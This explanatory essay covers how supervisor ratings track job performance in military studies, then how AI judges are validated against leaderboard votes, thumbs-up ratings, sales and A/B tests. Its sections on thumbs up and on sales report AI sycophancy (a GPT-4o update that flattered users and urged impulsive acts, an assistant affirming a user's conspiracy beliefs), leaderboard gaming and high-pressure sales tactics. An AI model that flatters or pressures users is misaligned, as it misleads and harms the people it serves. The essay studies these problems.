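To find out how closely ratings follow job performance, researchers need a better measure of performance to compare them with. The US military spent about a decade building one after a scoring error on its enlistment test. Between 1976 and 1980, it used the wrong formula to scale scores and let in about 250,000 people who would not normally have qualified. Congress wanted to know how these recruits were performing, but nobody could say, because the armed services had mostly assumed that the test predicted job performance without showing that it did.

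The Job Performance Measurement Project began in 1980. Its designers chose hands-on tests as the benchmark because they came closer to the job itself than anything except observing people at work. By September 1989 the services and the Defense Department had spent almost $28 million on the project. They developed hands-on tests for 28 military jobs. Each test took four to eight hours and had about 15 tasks, each with 10 to 150 steps. A trained observer marked every step as a pass or a fail.

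For example, naval machinist's mates took their test in a ship's engine room. In one task, an alarm signalled that the main engine's oil pump was losing pressure, and the sailor had to check the standby pumps, find the source of the problem, correct it if possible and report it. An observer can't see whether someone has read a gauge, so the sailor had to touch the gauge and say what it showed.

Choosing 15 tasks to represent a whole job took a lot of work. The Army's researchers began with about 800 tasks for each job. Military experts helped them discard tasks that were out of date, rare or not usually performed by first-term soldiers, which left 150. Fifteen experts then ranked these by their importance in a European war and judged their difficulty. Using these judgments, the researchers selected 30 tasks for a written test of job knowledge and used 15 of them in the hands-on test as well.

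Examiners who had been supervisors tended to step in and correct mistakes, so they had to learn to keep quiet. But when two of the services analysed their results, they found that the choice of examiner made virtually no difference to the scores. The National Research Council attributes this to scoring forms that left little room for personal judgement. The choice of tasks mattered much more. Someone who did well on one task often did badly on another, so 15 tasks gave only a rough picture of what a person could do.

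### How ratings compared

The Army collected hands-on scores, written test scores and ratings from 5,200 soldiers in nine jobs. The rating scales described the behaviour that went with each score, which was the standard remedy for vague and global judgements. The table gives the correlations the National Research Council reports between each measure and the hands-on score.

| Army job | Ratings | Written test |
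|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | .28 | .44 |
| Cannon crewman | .25 | .41 |
| Tank crewman | .27 | .47 |
| Radio teletype operator | .28 | .56 |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic | .18 | .35 |
| Motor transport operator | .24 | .43 |
| Administrative specialist | .22 | .57 |
| Medical specialist | .22 | .46 |
| Military police | .28 | .37 |

The ratings did worse than the written test in every job. Even the highest correlation, .28, means that ratings and hands-on scores shared only about 8% of their variation.

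The Navy and Air Force reported supervisors' ratings separately, and the correlations between these ratings and hands-on scores ranged from .15 for air traffic controllers to .37 for avionics specialists. Peers' ratings did no better overall, with correlations from .09 to .45. The Air Force also tried structured interviews, in which people stood beside the equipment and described how they would do a task. For air traffic controllers, interview scores correlated .81 with hands-on scores, compared with .15 for supervisors' ratings.

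However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to ratings. The Army's written tests covered every task in the hands-on tests, and both kinds of test measured what a soldier could do when asked. A rating reflects months of ordinary work, including how hard the soldier tried. A low correlation between ratings and hands-on scores could mean that ratings are bad, or that they measure something else.

### What hands-on tests leave out

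The Army's results partly support the second explanation. Its researchers reduced about 270 measurements of each soldier to five aspects of performance. Two were technical: proficiency in the soldier's own job and in general soldiering. The other three were effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing. The researchers measured these three mainly through ratings, along with some administrative records. Hands-on tests don't assess them, but an army cares about them.

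The choice of criterion also affected which entrance tests looked worthwhile. Tests of mental ability best predicted the two technical aspects of performance, and measures of temperament and interests added little. Those measures did improve predictions of effort, discipline and fitness, and were sometimes the best predictors. If the Army had relied on hands-on tests alone, it could easily have concluded that a recruit's temperament hardly mattered.

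The project's designers deliberately left out motivation because they wanted to measure how well soldiers could do the job rather than how well they usually did it. The National Research Council defends this choice by arguing that the enlistment test helps decide which job a recruit gets, and that effort and discipline don't help with that decision because they are useful in every job. This defence is reasonable for assigning recruits to jobs, but much weaker for an employer deciding whether to hire someone at all.

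Hands-on tests can be deficient even as measures of skill. Some tasks were too dangerous, slow or expensive to test, so the Air Force added interviews. Other tasks were mainly intellectual. To show that they could lead a platoon through enemy territory, Marines moved chips across a model landscape, which is quite different from leading a real platoon. Someone also has to decide how much each task should count towards the total, and that choice affects which entrance tests appear valid.

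Records of sales or output don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are contaminated by working conditions. As the National Research Council points out, results depend on the state of the equipment, what coworkers do and the economy. Ordinary records can also miss the most important parts of a job, because emergencies are rare and complicated troubleshooting happens mostly in someone's head.

### How far do supervisors agree?

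Interrater reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of workers they both know. For years the standard estimate was .52, from a 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt. They also found that individual supervisors were quite consistent over time, with a correlation of .81 between their ratings on different occasions. So most of the unreliability comes from supervisors disagreeing with each other rather than changing their minds.

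The .52 estimate came from 40 samples, but about three quarters of the workers were in a single study. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 samples using a method that stops large studies from dominating the result. It found a reliability of .65 overall, .57 for managers and .68 for other workers.

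Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) objected in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* that some of the older studies had compared a worker's direct supervisor with a more senior manager, who would normally see less of the work. They found only 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker, and these also gave an average reliability of .65. Reliability was a little higher when supervisors made the ratings for research (.67) than for the organisation's normal appraisals (.60).

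These differences affect the correction for attenuation. Suppose a hiring test has an observed correlation of .25 with supervisors' ratings. With a reliability of .52 the corrected figure is

$$\frac{.25}{\sqrt{.52}}=.35$$

and with .65 it is .31. In terms of variance, the test would account for 12% of performance on the old estimate and just under 10% on the new one. For managers the corrected correlation would be .33 and for other workers .30. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against using one average for all jobs, and recommend an estimate from the same kind of job or the same organisation. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* gives similar advice, and adds that no correction is better than an inaccurate one.

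The pattern in the military results remains after correcting for unreliability. Because those results relate two measures of performance, the correction has to include the reliability of both. If reliability is .52 for the ratings and .72 for the hands-on tests, the Army's correlations for ratings rise from .18–.28 to .29–.46. The .52 is generous to the ratings, because a lower reliability means a larger correction, and the .72 is an estimate from the Navy's engine-room test. If the written tests had a reliability of .85, as the National Research Council assumes in a similar calculation, their correlations rise to .45–.73. The written test still has the higher correlation in all nine jobs, although only barely for military police.

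### Is disagreement error?

All these corrections treat disagreement between supervisors as error. Psychologists have argued about that assumption since at least 2000, when Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended it and Murphy and DeShon attacked it. Schmidt and his colleagues held that only interrater reliability was appropriate for correcting a validity coefficient, and that it covered every relevant source of error, including leniency, halo, momentary lapses and the rater's mood on the day. Murphy and DeShon saw no clear justification for treating everything on which raters differ as unreliable. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the point with one supervisor who sees an employee mostly with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. If the employee is better at one than the other, the supervisors' ratings should differ.

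Lance and colleagues agree with Murphy and DeShon and describe a test of the idea. If supervisors, peers and subordinates each have their own consistent view of a worker, and the differences between these views are pure bias, then what is distinctive about each view should be unrelated to outside evidence of the worker's ability. In a study of 261 Air Force mechanics, the researchers compared the views of supervisors, peers and the mechanics themselves with measures such as mechanical aptitude, technical-school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction. A later study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force jobs gave much the same result.

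In *Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors*, Hoffman and Woehr studied 440 people on an executive business course. Subordinates' views were most closely related to measures of leadership skill, and peers' views to measures of interpersonal skill. That makes sense if each group sees different parts of a manager's behavior.

These studies are good evidence that not all disagreement is error, but they don't establish how much of it is valid. Half of the correlations for the mechanics were not significant. Some of the outside measures were also things that raters might have known about. A supervisor who knows that a mechanic did well at technical school may expect good work and rate accordingly, as Lefkowitz and Battista's supervisors did in the first month. The correlation would then reflect contamination. And the argument is stronger for raters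 in different positions than for two supervisors, who are more likely to see the same side of a worker. (Lance and colleagues cite other research in which raters at the same level also had consistent personal differences.)

Lance and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using .52 in corrections. Their alternative reliability estimate averages .89 for their 520 managers, which would raise an observed correlation of .25 only to .26. This estimate is probably too high. The calculation measures how well the other ratings predict each rating, and the best predictors are the same rater's scores on the other scales. It therefore counts a rater's consistent likes and dislikes as reliable, whether or not they relate to the work.

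LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, also reject the usual correction, but they do so because they think the ratings are too poor to correct. Older studies suggested that a single test could account for at most about 16% of the variation in job performance, while many recent ones reported between 16% and 36%. LeBreton and colleagues argue that the increase often came from researchers' willingness to correct for very low reliabilities, not from better tests. When they applied the usual corrections to several tests at once, the tests together appeared to account for a suspiciously large share of the variation in performance. Correcting for a reliability of .52, for example, nearly doubles the share of variance explained, so tests that together accounted for 52% of the variation in ratings would appear to predict performance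 perfectly.

In an article published the same year, Shen and three colleagues replied that the best estimate was still .52. A decade later, Shen and other researchers raised the estimate to .65.

Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) revived the argument in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*. They noted that only about 25% of the variation in ratings is due to the person being rated, meaning that it is common to all raters and scales. Most of the rest depends on who does the rating. They argued that a hiring test can't predict that part because the applicant hasn't met the raters yet. A test that correlates .20 with ratings accounts for 4% of their total variation, but for 16% of the part it could predict. By the same reasoning, tests of mental ability account for about 40% of the predictable part in complex jobs.

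Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, replied that much more than 25% is predictable. The 25% includes only what supervisors, peers and subordinates all agree on, and only what applies to every aspect of performance. But two supervisors may both notice something that subordinates never see, or agree that someone is technically strong and hard to work with. Those judgements are repeatable, and a test can predict them. Sackett and colleagues added up all the parts that were repeatable across raters in the data Foster and colleagues had used. The total was 67.7%, or 52.5% if disagreement between individual questions on the form also counts as error. If 67.7% is predictable, the 4% becomes 5.9%, and the observed correlation of .20 rises to .24. Foster and colleagues' method would raise it to .40.

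Sackett and colleagues have the stronger argument, and their 67.7% is reassuringly close to the .65 from the two recent meta-analyses. But their calculation measures agreement between supervisors. Two supervisors who share a prejudice will agree about it, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, and the reliability estimate will count the prejudice as true performance.

Whether the remaining disagreement is error depends on what an employer wants to know. If the employer wants to predict how well a new employee will satisfy one particular supervisor, that supervisor's quirks are part of the criterion. They are mostly noise if the goal is to predict performance under whichever supervisor the employee happens to get. For the employee who deals with both clients and logistics, it is sensible to keep both ratings. The employer cares about both kinds of work, so a correction that treats the difference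 between the ratings as noise would discard useful information.

### Human raters of AI outputs

Developers who validate an AI judge against human ratings can expect the halo effect too. When people give separate scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, all three may well reflect the same overall impression. The managers' data suggest a simple check, which is to see whether one person's scores for different qualities agree much more closely than different people's scores for the same quality. If they do, there is little reason to trust the separate scores.

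Disagreement between raters may be a smaller problem with AI answers than with workers. Two supervisors often see different work, whereas two people who rate the same answer read the same text. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Burke and colleagues in which two raters watched the same worker at the same time and in the same setting, and reliabilities were around .80. If two raters disagree about a single answer, either at least one of them has made a mistake or they have applied different standards. If their standards differ, averaging the two scores will hide that. People who rate whole models can also disagree because, like supervisors, they have seen different behaviour, since each user has had different conversations with the model.

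It is also much easier to find extra raters for an answer than extra supervisors for a worker. In 1926 *Procedures in employment psychology* was already recommending the average of independent ratings by at least three people who knew the worker well. The benefit follows from a standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, where $r$ is the reliability of one:

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

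Using three raters instead of one raises reliability from .52 to .76, or from .65 to .85. *On putting the horse raters and criteria before the cart*, another reply to Foster and colleagues, points out that better-trained raters are more reliable, so an organisation needs fewer of them. But adding raters removes only the errors that they don't share, so it won't remove a shared liking for confident answers.

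When examiners in the military's hands-on tests marked small, observable steps, scores depended heavily on which tasks were in the test but hardly at all on who the examiner was. A developer who can break a good answer down into similar steps would probably gain more from collecting ratings on additional prompts than from paying more people to rate the same ones.

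## What do users' votes, ratings and purchases leave out or let in?

Few users of an AI product will fill in a rating form as a supervisor does, but many vote, press a thumbs-up button, buy something or come back the next day. Like supervisors' ratings, these reactions are convenient measures, and developers can collect millions of them for very little money.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Voters on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) can choose one of two answers, call a tie or choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses which two models they compare and shows the models' names only after they vote, so a model's reputation can't sway them.

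The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

On the published scale, a lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of its votes against the other.

A model's strength, in this sense, includes anything that makes voters prefer its answers. In 2024 the site's operators tried to find out how much of that strength came from style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang expanded the equation to include how the two answers differed in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

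The adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard that uses the same method. So a researcher who checked a judge against the default ranking in 2024 and again in 2026 would have used two different criteria with the same name.

Tone also affects votes. In a later analysis, Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The negative answers probably did well because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Those users wanted that tone, so an adjustment that removed the effect of tone would also remove some of the effect of quality.

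The same difficulty affects every adjustment for style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated the effects of 13 features of the answers together, controlling for which model wrote each answer. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and those with one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary had 17% higher odds. For an answer that would otherwise win half its votes, this means winning about 53% or 54%, respectively.

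These effects are small on a single vote, but a model that always writes in the same style benefits every time. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell 48.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. In the notation used earlier, style belongs partly to the relevant part $R$ and partly to contamination $C$, and the regression removes both. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better.

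Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. A developer choosing between two judges could likewise correlate each judge with both rankings. If one judge correlates better only with the raw ranking, its advantage probably depends on style, though the developer would still have to decide whether users are right to care about style.

No adjustment for style can recover what voters never noticed, such as an invented reference that they didn't check.

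Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines votes on fixed versions of models over many months and concludes that voters became pickier. Rising standards should affect how often voters choose "both are bad" more than which answer wins, because the same voter judges both answers. A developer who uses the rate of "both are bad" votes to check a judge's absolute scores could therefore mistake a change in the voters for a fault in the judge.

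### Which models reach the leaderboard

A leaderboard score also depends on the private testing a company did before it published the model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google.

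Publishing the best of several scores biases the result upward even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise.

That is correct, but the bias comes from noise. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical copies independently and published the best result, that score would on average be about 2 standard errors, or a little over 20 points, above the true value. Extra votes shrink the gain. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive after release.

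Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size: it gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the authors had assumed the versions would vary, which is a fair criticism. It also agreed to label some scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. (Neither side was disinterested. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard.)

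New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097. Helping companies find their best version is good, as Arena argues, if voters prefer that version because it is more useful. But a company that keeps the most popular of 27 versions may be selecting for cheerfulness, and new voters will like a cheerful model as much as the old ones did. When Arena adjusted its scores for tone, emojis and formatting, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped.

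Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that Arena's first response did not address companies' incentives. If companies can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score, they have a reason to tune their models to the leaderboard.

Training on data from the leaderboard can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. The result still shows that a model's win rate with an AI judge can improve far more than its performance elsewhere.

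A disagreement between a judge and the Arena leaderboard is therefore hard to interpret. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* had a judge compare every model with a single reference model instead of with all the others. For a dozen choices of reference model, the resulting rankings agreed closely with the ranking from the judge's own full set of comparisons (Kendall's tau of .91 to .96), but much less with Arena's (.43 to .54). The disagreements with Arena could come from the judge's mistakes, voters' preferences about style, or private testing by some of the companies.

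### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on these marks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

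OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

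The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more approval from users and then tested whether users approved of it. The company's measures in such tests include thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. If users give more thumbs up to flattering answers, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in the tests.

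OpenAI blamed the thumbs ratings only in part. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

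An experiment gives clearer evidence that flattery can raise ratings. In one part of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), each participant considered one of four hypothetical conflicts with another person and saw either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI reply. On the study's rating scales, sycophancy raised the judged quality of the reply by 0.63 points and trust in the AI's performance by 0.46. It also raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. An AI judge that penalized replies for harming the relationship would look less accurate if it were validated against these quality ratings.

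Participants who saw a sycophantic reply were also 0.82 points more willing to use the AI again. They were stating intentions about imaginary situations, but if people act on such intentions, a developer can't solve the problem by replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a measure of whether users return.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for similar harm in real use. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether the assistant might distort what users believed, valued or did. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, most often because the assistant agreed with something it should have questioned. In one group of conversations, it repeatedly told users that ordinary events confirmed a conspiracy against them. Conversations with potential for harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the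 average conversation.

Severe cases are so rare that a judge could miss all of them with almost no drop in a validity coefficient calculated over all conversations. The classifiers flagged moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A thumbs up is therefore probably a safer criterion for a judge of coding help than for a judge of personal advice.

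### When judges fail to predict satisfaction

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* used more careful ratings gathered in interviews. It tested a research assistant that reads a user's chosen papers, writes a profile of the user's interests, proposes ways to tailor a report and writes the report. Twenty-one computer science researchers used it for 90 minutes each. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common flaws that the developers' own metrics had missed, such as profiles that used the wrong terms for someone's field and reports that were too vague to be useful.

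The researchers then tested whether four AI judges could have predicted the complaints. For each flaw, they matched every output a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other for being closest in style to the disliked output. The judges received the information the user had seen, a definition of the flaw and six examples. Always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better.

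This is a harder test than it sounds, because a judge can fail it and still have some validity. Suppose a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac13\times .50+\tfrac23\times .75=.67$$

which is no better than the constant guess. But its verdicts correlate .25 with the user's, which is close to the matchmaking judge's .27. The four judges may have been poor, but this test can't distinguish a judge with no validity from one with a modest amount.

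Some of the failures do look like the judges' fault. A researcher is the best authority on what she works on, so a judge that approves a profile misstating it is wrong. Changing the number of examples given to the judges had little effect on their accuracy, though the paper suggests that a model trained on more ratings might do better.

Other failures may be due to flaws in the criterion. Some users rejected a proposed action because they doubted that the tool could carry it out, and one avoided complicated actions until the tool had shown that it understood the basics. Those choices reflect what users expected of the tool as well as the quality of the proposals. Users also rated the reports before relying on them in their work, and the authors warn that people find it hard to predict what will help them.

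Asking the same users to rate the same outputs again some weeks later could show how repeatable their ratings are. If the two sets of ratings correlated only .40, even a judge that captured everything repeatable in them could not be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{.40}=.63$ with either set. The study can't estimate this repeatability because each output had one rating from one person. Its results are a good reason not to use these judges in place of the users, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the judges can recognise a good report.

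### What a sale measures

A purchase doesn't depend on how someone feels about a rating scale. The matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues is the most detailed test so far of a judge against purchases. Between March and July 2025, the platform logged 59,316 conversations, of which 319 ended in a sale. The main sample was 60 conversations, all handled by human consultants, and 25 of them ended in a sale. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on each of the seven dimensions.

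| Dimension | Correlation with a sale | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | .37 | 20% | 10% |
| Pacing | .35 | 20% | 40% |
| Empathy | .18 | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy about the product | .16 | 10% | 15% |
| Handling objections | .14 | 15% | 15% |
| Consistency with the brand | .14 | 5% | 10% |
| Memory of the conversation | .02 | 10% | 0% |
| **Overall score, original weights** | **.27** | | |
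| **Overall score, new weights** | **.35** | | |

Pacing means judging when to move towards a sale and when to hold back. Only finding out needs and pacing remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. Chen and colleagues describe the original overall score as equally weighted, but the weights ran from 5% to 20%. With truly equal weights, the correlation was .23.

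The overall score predicted sales less well than either of its two best parts. Changing the weights raised its correlation to .35, the same as pacing alone. The new weights came from a pilot study, which explains why finding out needs, the best predictor in the larger sample, was given a weight of only 10%. When the researchers instead chose weights on three quarters of the sample and tested them on the remaining quarter, the correlation averaged .29, compared with .18 for equal weights. But each test used only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely. Because the full sample had only 60 conversations, the true value of the .37 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .13 to .57.

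The coefficients also depend on how the researchers chose the sample. Sales made up 42% of it, but only about 0.5% of the platform's conversations. Conversations that led to a sale scored 0.56 standard deviations higher overall than those that didn't. For a pass/fail outcome with a success rate of $p$, a difference of $d$ standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of

$$r=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+\dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

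With $p=.42$ this gives .27, in line with the study. With $p=.0054$, the rate on the platform, it gives .04. The judge would be just as good at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, but its correlation with sales over everything it scored would look close to useless. (The sampling rules differed as well: conversations with a sale needed at least five messages from the parent, and the others at least eight.)

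The pilot study shows how a small sample can mislead. Among its 14 conversations, those that ended without a deal scored higher on average (2.70) than those that ended with one (2.48), so better conversations seemed to sell less. But all three deals came from human consultants, whose conversations the researchers had picked from completed sales, while the AI consultant conducted ten of the other 11 conversations. The AI scored much higher than the humans on memory and lower on pacing. The comparison was therefore mostly between humans and an AI, much like Schultzberg's example in which two classes of product change together create a correlation. In the larger, all-human sample, the relationship reversed.

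The choice of criterion mattered even within the pilot. In addition to whether there was a deal, the researchers used a scale of how far the parent's trust had developed. The same 14 overall scores correlated +.36 with that scale, though with so few conversations the correlation was not statistically significant.

A sale also leaves out whether the parent was well served. In the successful conversations that the researchers examined, half the parents later showed a loss of trust, and 43% mentioned a refund. If the study's 25 sales were typical, about 11 of the buyers would have mentioned a refund. Counting those sales as failures could change every correlation in the table.

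Sales also depend on what parents wanted before the conversation started. In 23% of 30 successful conversations, the parent decided quickly because of an existing need. The study didn't control for this. A parent who is ready to buy answers questions willingly and raises few objections, so the consultant may appear to identify needs thoroughly and choose the right moments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pacing score may partly measure how cooperative the parent was. If so, training consultants to score higher on pacing might not increase sales.

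Pressure is a more serious problem, because it may increase sales. All the human consultants created urgency when they discussed the price by suggesting that the offer was scarce. Some buyers were elderly parents with little experience of technology who bought on impulse late at night. The judge had no dimension for pressure. If it had, and if pressure helped to close sales, weighting each dimension by its correlation with sales would have rewarded pressure.

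Chen and colleagues partly guard against this with a rule that a consultant who keeps selling after three refusals can score no more than 1 for pacing and 2.4 overall. They justify the rule by arguing that persistence after a clear refusal is harassment, an ethical judgement that sales data could not have supplied. The rule doesn't cover a consultant who creates false urgency before the parent has refused.

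### A/B tests

An A/B test deals with the problem that some users already intend to buy. It assigns users to the old or new version at random, so those users should be divided about evenly between the two, and a difference in sales is then an effect of the version. But the version may still have increased sales by pressuring users, and the test provides evidence about a judge only if it compares the right things.

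*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Netflix. A model wrote short explanations of why a film or series might suit someone, and AI judges rejected the bad ones. The system revised a rejected explanation up to three times and dropped it if it still failed. For five weeks, Netflix compared members who saw the approved explanations with members who saw none. The explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and browsing sessions that ended with something to watch by 0.3%.

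Kong and colleagues conclude that the explanations were useful, and the test supports that. But it doesn't validate the judges, because no group saw explanations that the judges hadn't checked. If unchecked explanations would also have raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2%, the judges added nothing to that result, and if the increase would have been 0.3%, the judges reduced it, perhaps by blocking explanations that members would have liked. To separate the judges' effect from that of the explanations, Netflix would have needed a third group with unchecked explanations. It had good reason to avoid this, since an offensive explanation could damage members' trust.

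Another way to validate a judge is to show it both versions from a past A/B test and ask which one won. Agencies that run these tests for commercial websites publish collections of them. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used a collection with 337 clear results, and the new version had won in 76% of them. In collections like this, always choosing the new version is right about 75–85% of the time, because teams build versions they expect to win and agencies like to publish their successes. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of new designs improve the main measure, so always choosing the new version would usually be wrong.

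Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In one group of 33 tests, the judge was unanimous across repeated votes and picked the winner 76% of the time, but the new version had won 94% of the tests. The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it chose the new version in both tests that the old version had won. Its kappa was −.10. A rule that always chooses the new version has a kappa of 0, however often it is right, because its observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

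Over 330 tests, the judge's kappa was .14, a little better than chance. Of the recorded winners, 44% were doubtful because they came from tests in which the difference was not statistically significant. On the significant tests, kappa was .11, with an interval that included zero. Dooskin suggests that the agency chose winners in close tests partly by conventional wisdom about good web pages, and that the judge had learned the same wisdom. The small drop from .14 to .11 is weak evidence for this. But Dooskin also found that 15 practitioners agreed well with each other (.53) and not at all with the results (−.03), so practitioners do seem to share an unreliable idea of what works.

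Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction. Most of the paper's results are unfavourable to the general idea, but they support the company's product, which makes a prediction only when its judge is confident. The evidence for that product is thin. Among confident predictions on significant tests, kappa was .31, with an interval from .03 to .56, and the separate check on 33 tests did not confirm the benefit.

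Even a well-run A/B test can give a different result from a good judge if users change what they ask for. In an invented example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), 100 users ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the new model's emails are more often excellent. Users who get an excellent email trust the model with a harder one next, and users who get a poor one leave. On hard emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%.

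In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones, and the new model receives 10 routine and 80 hard. Their success rates are

$$\frac{80(.9)+10(.3)}{90}=83\%\qquad\frac{10(.9)+80(.7)}{90}=72\%$$

The new model is at least as good as the old one on every kind of request, but the old one would score higher in an A/B test that counts usable emails. A judge that compared the two models on the same requests would correctly prefer the new one, but the A/B test would make the judge look wrong. A model could also raise its success rate by steering users towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting what users asked for alongside how often the model succeeded.

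### Faults that judges may share

AI judges favour some of the same styles that people do. *From Lists to Emojis* found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to significantly bias a reward model. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety.

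Flattery is another contaminant that a judge is likely to share, at least if the judge is a reward model trained on thumbs-up data, since it learns whatever users reward. A judge can't share a contaminant that never appears in the text, such as the number of versions a company tested in private, and that kind will usually make the judge look worse than it is. A buyer's intentions are an intermediate case, because they often show in what the buyer writes.

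| Measure | What it omits | What contaminates it | Would a judge share the contaminant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard votes | Errors that voters don't notice, later consequences | Length, formatting and tone where they don't help the user; private testing | Style: yes. Private testing: no |
| Thumbs up and down | Harm that appears later or affects other people | Flattery and agreement | Probably, especially if developers trained it on thumbs |
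| Satisfaction ratings | Whether the output proves useful later | Expectations of the tool | Usually not, unless it sees the same cues |
| Purchases | Whether the buyer was well served | Existing intention to buy, pressure | Partly, because both can show in the conversation |
| Use and engagement in A/B tests | Why people used the product, and whether it helped them | Flattery, changes in what users ask for | Flattery: probably. Changes in requests: not if it scores fixed prompts |
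| Winners in A/B-test collections | Failed tests that nobody published | Selection of successes, winners chosen without significant results | Yes, if it prefers new versions or follows the same conventional wisdom |

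## Do passing tests and expert grades show that work was done well?

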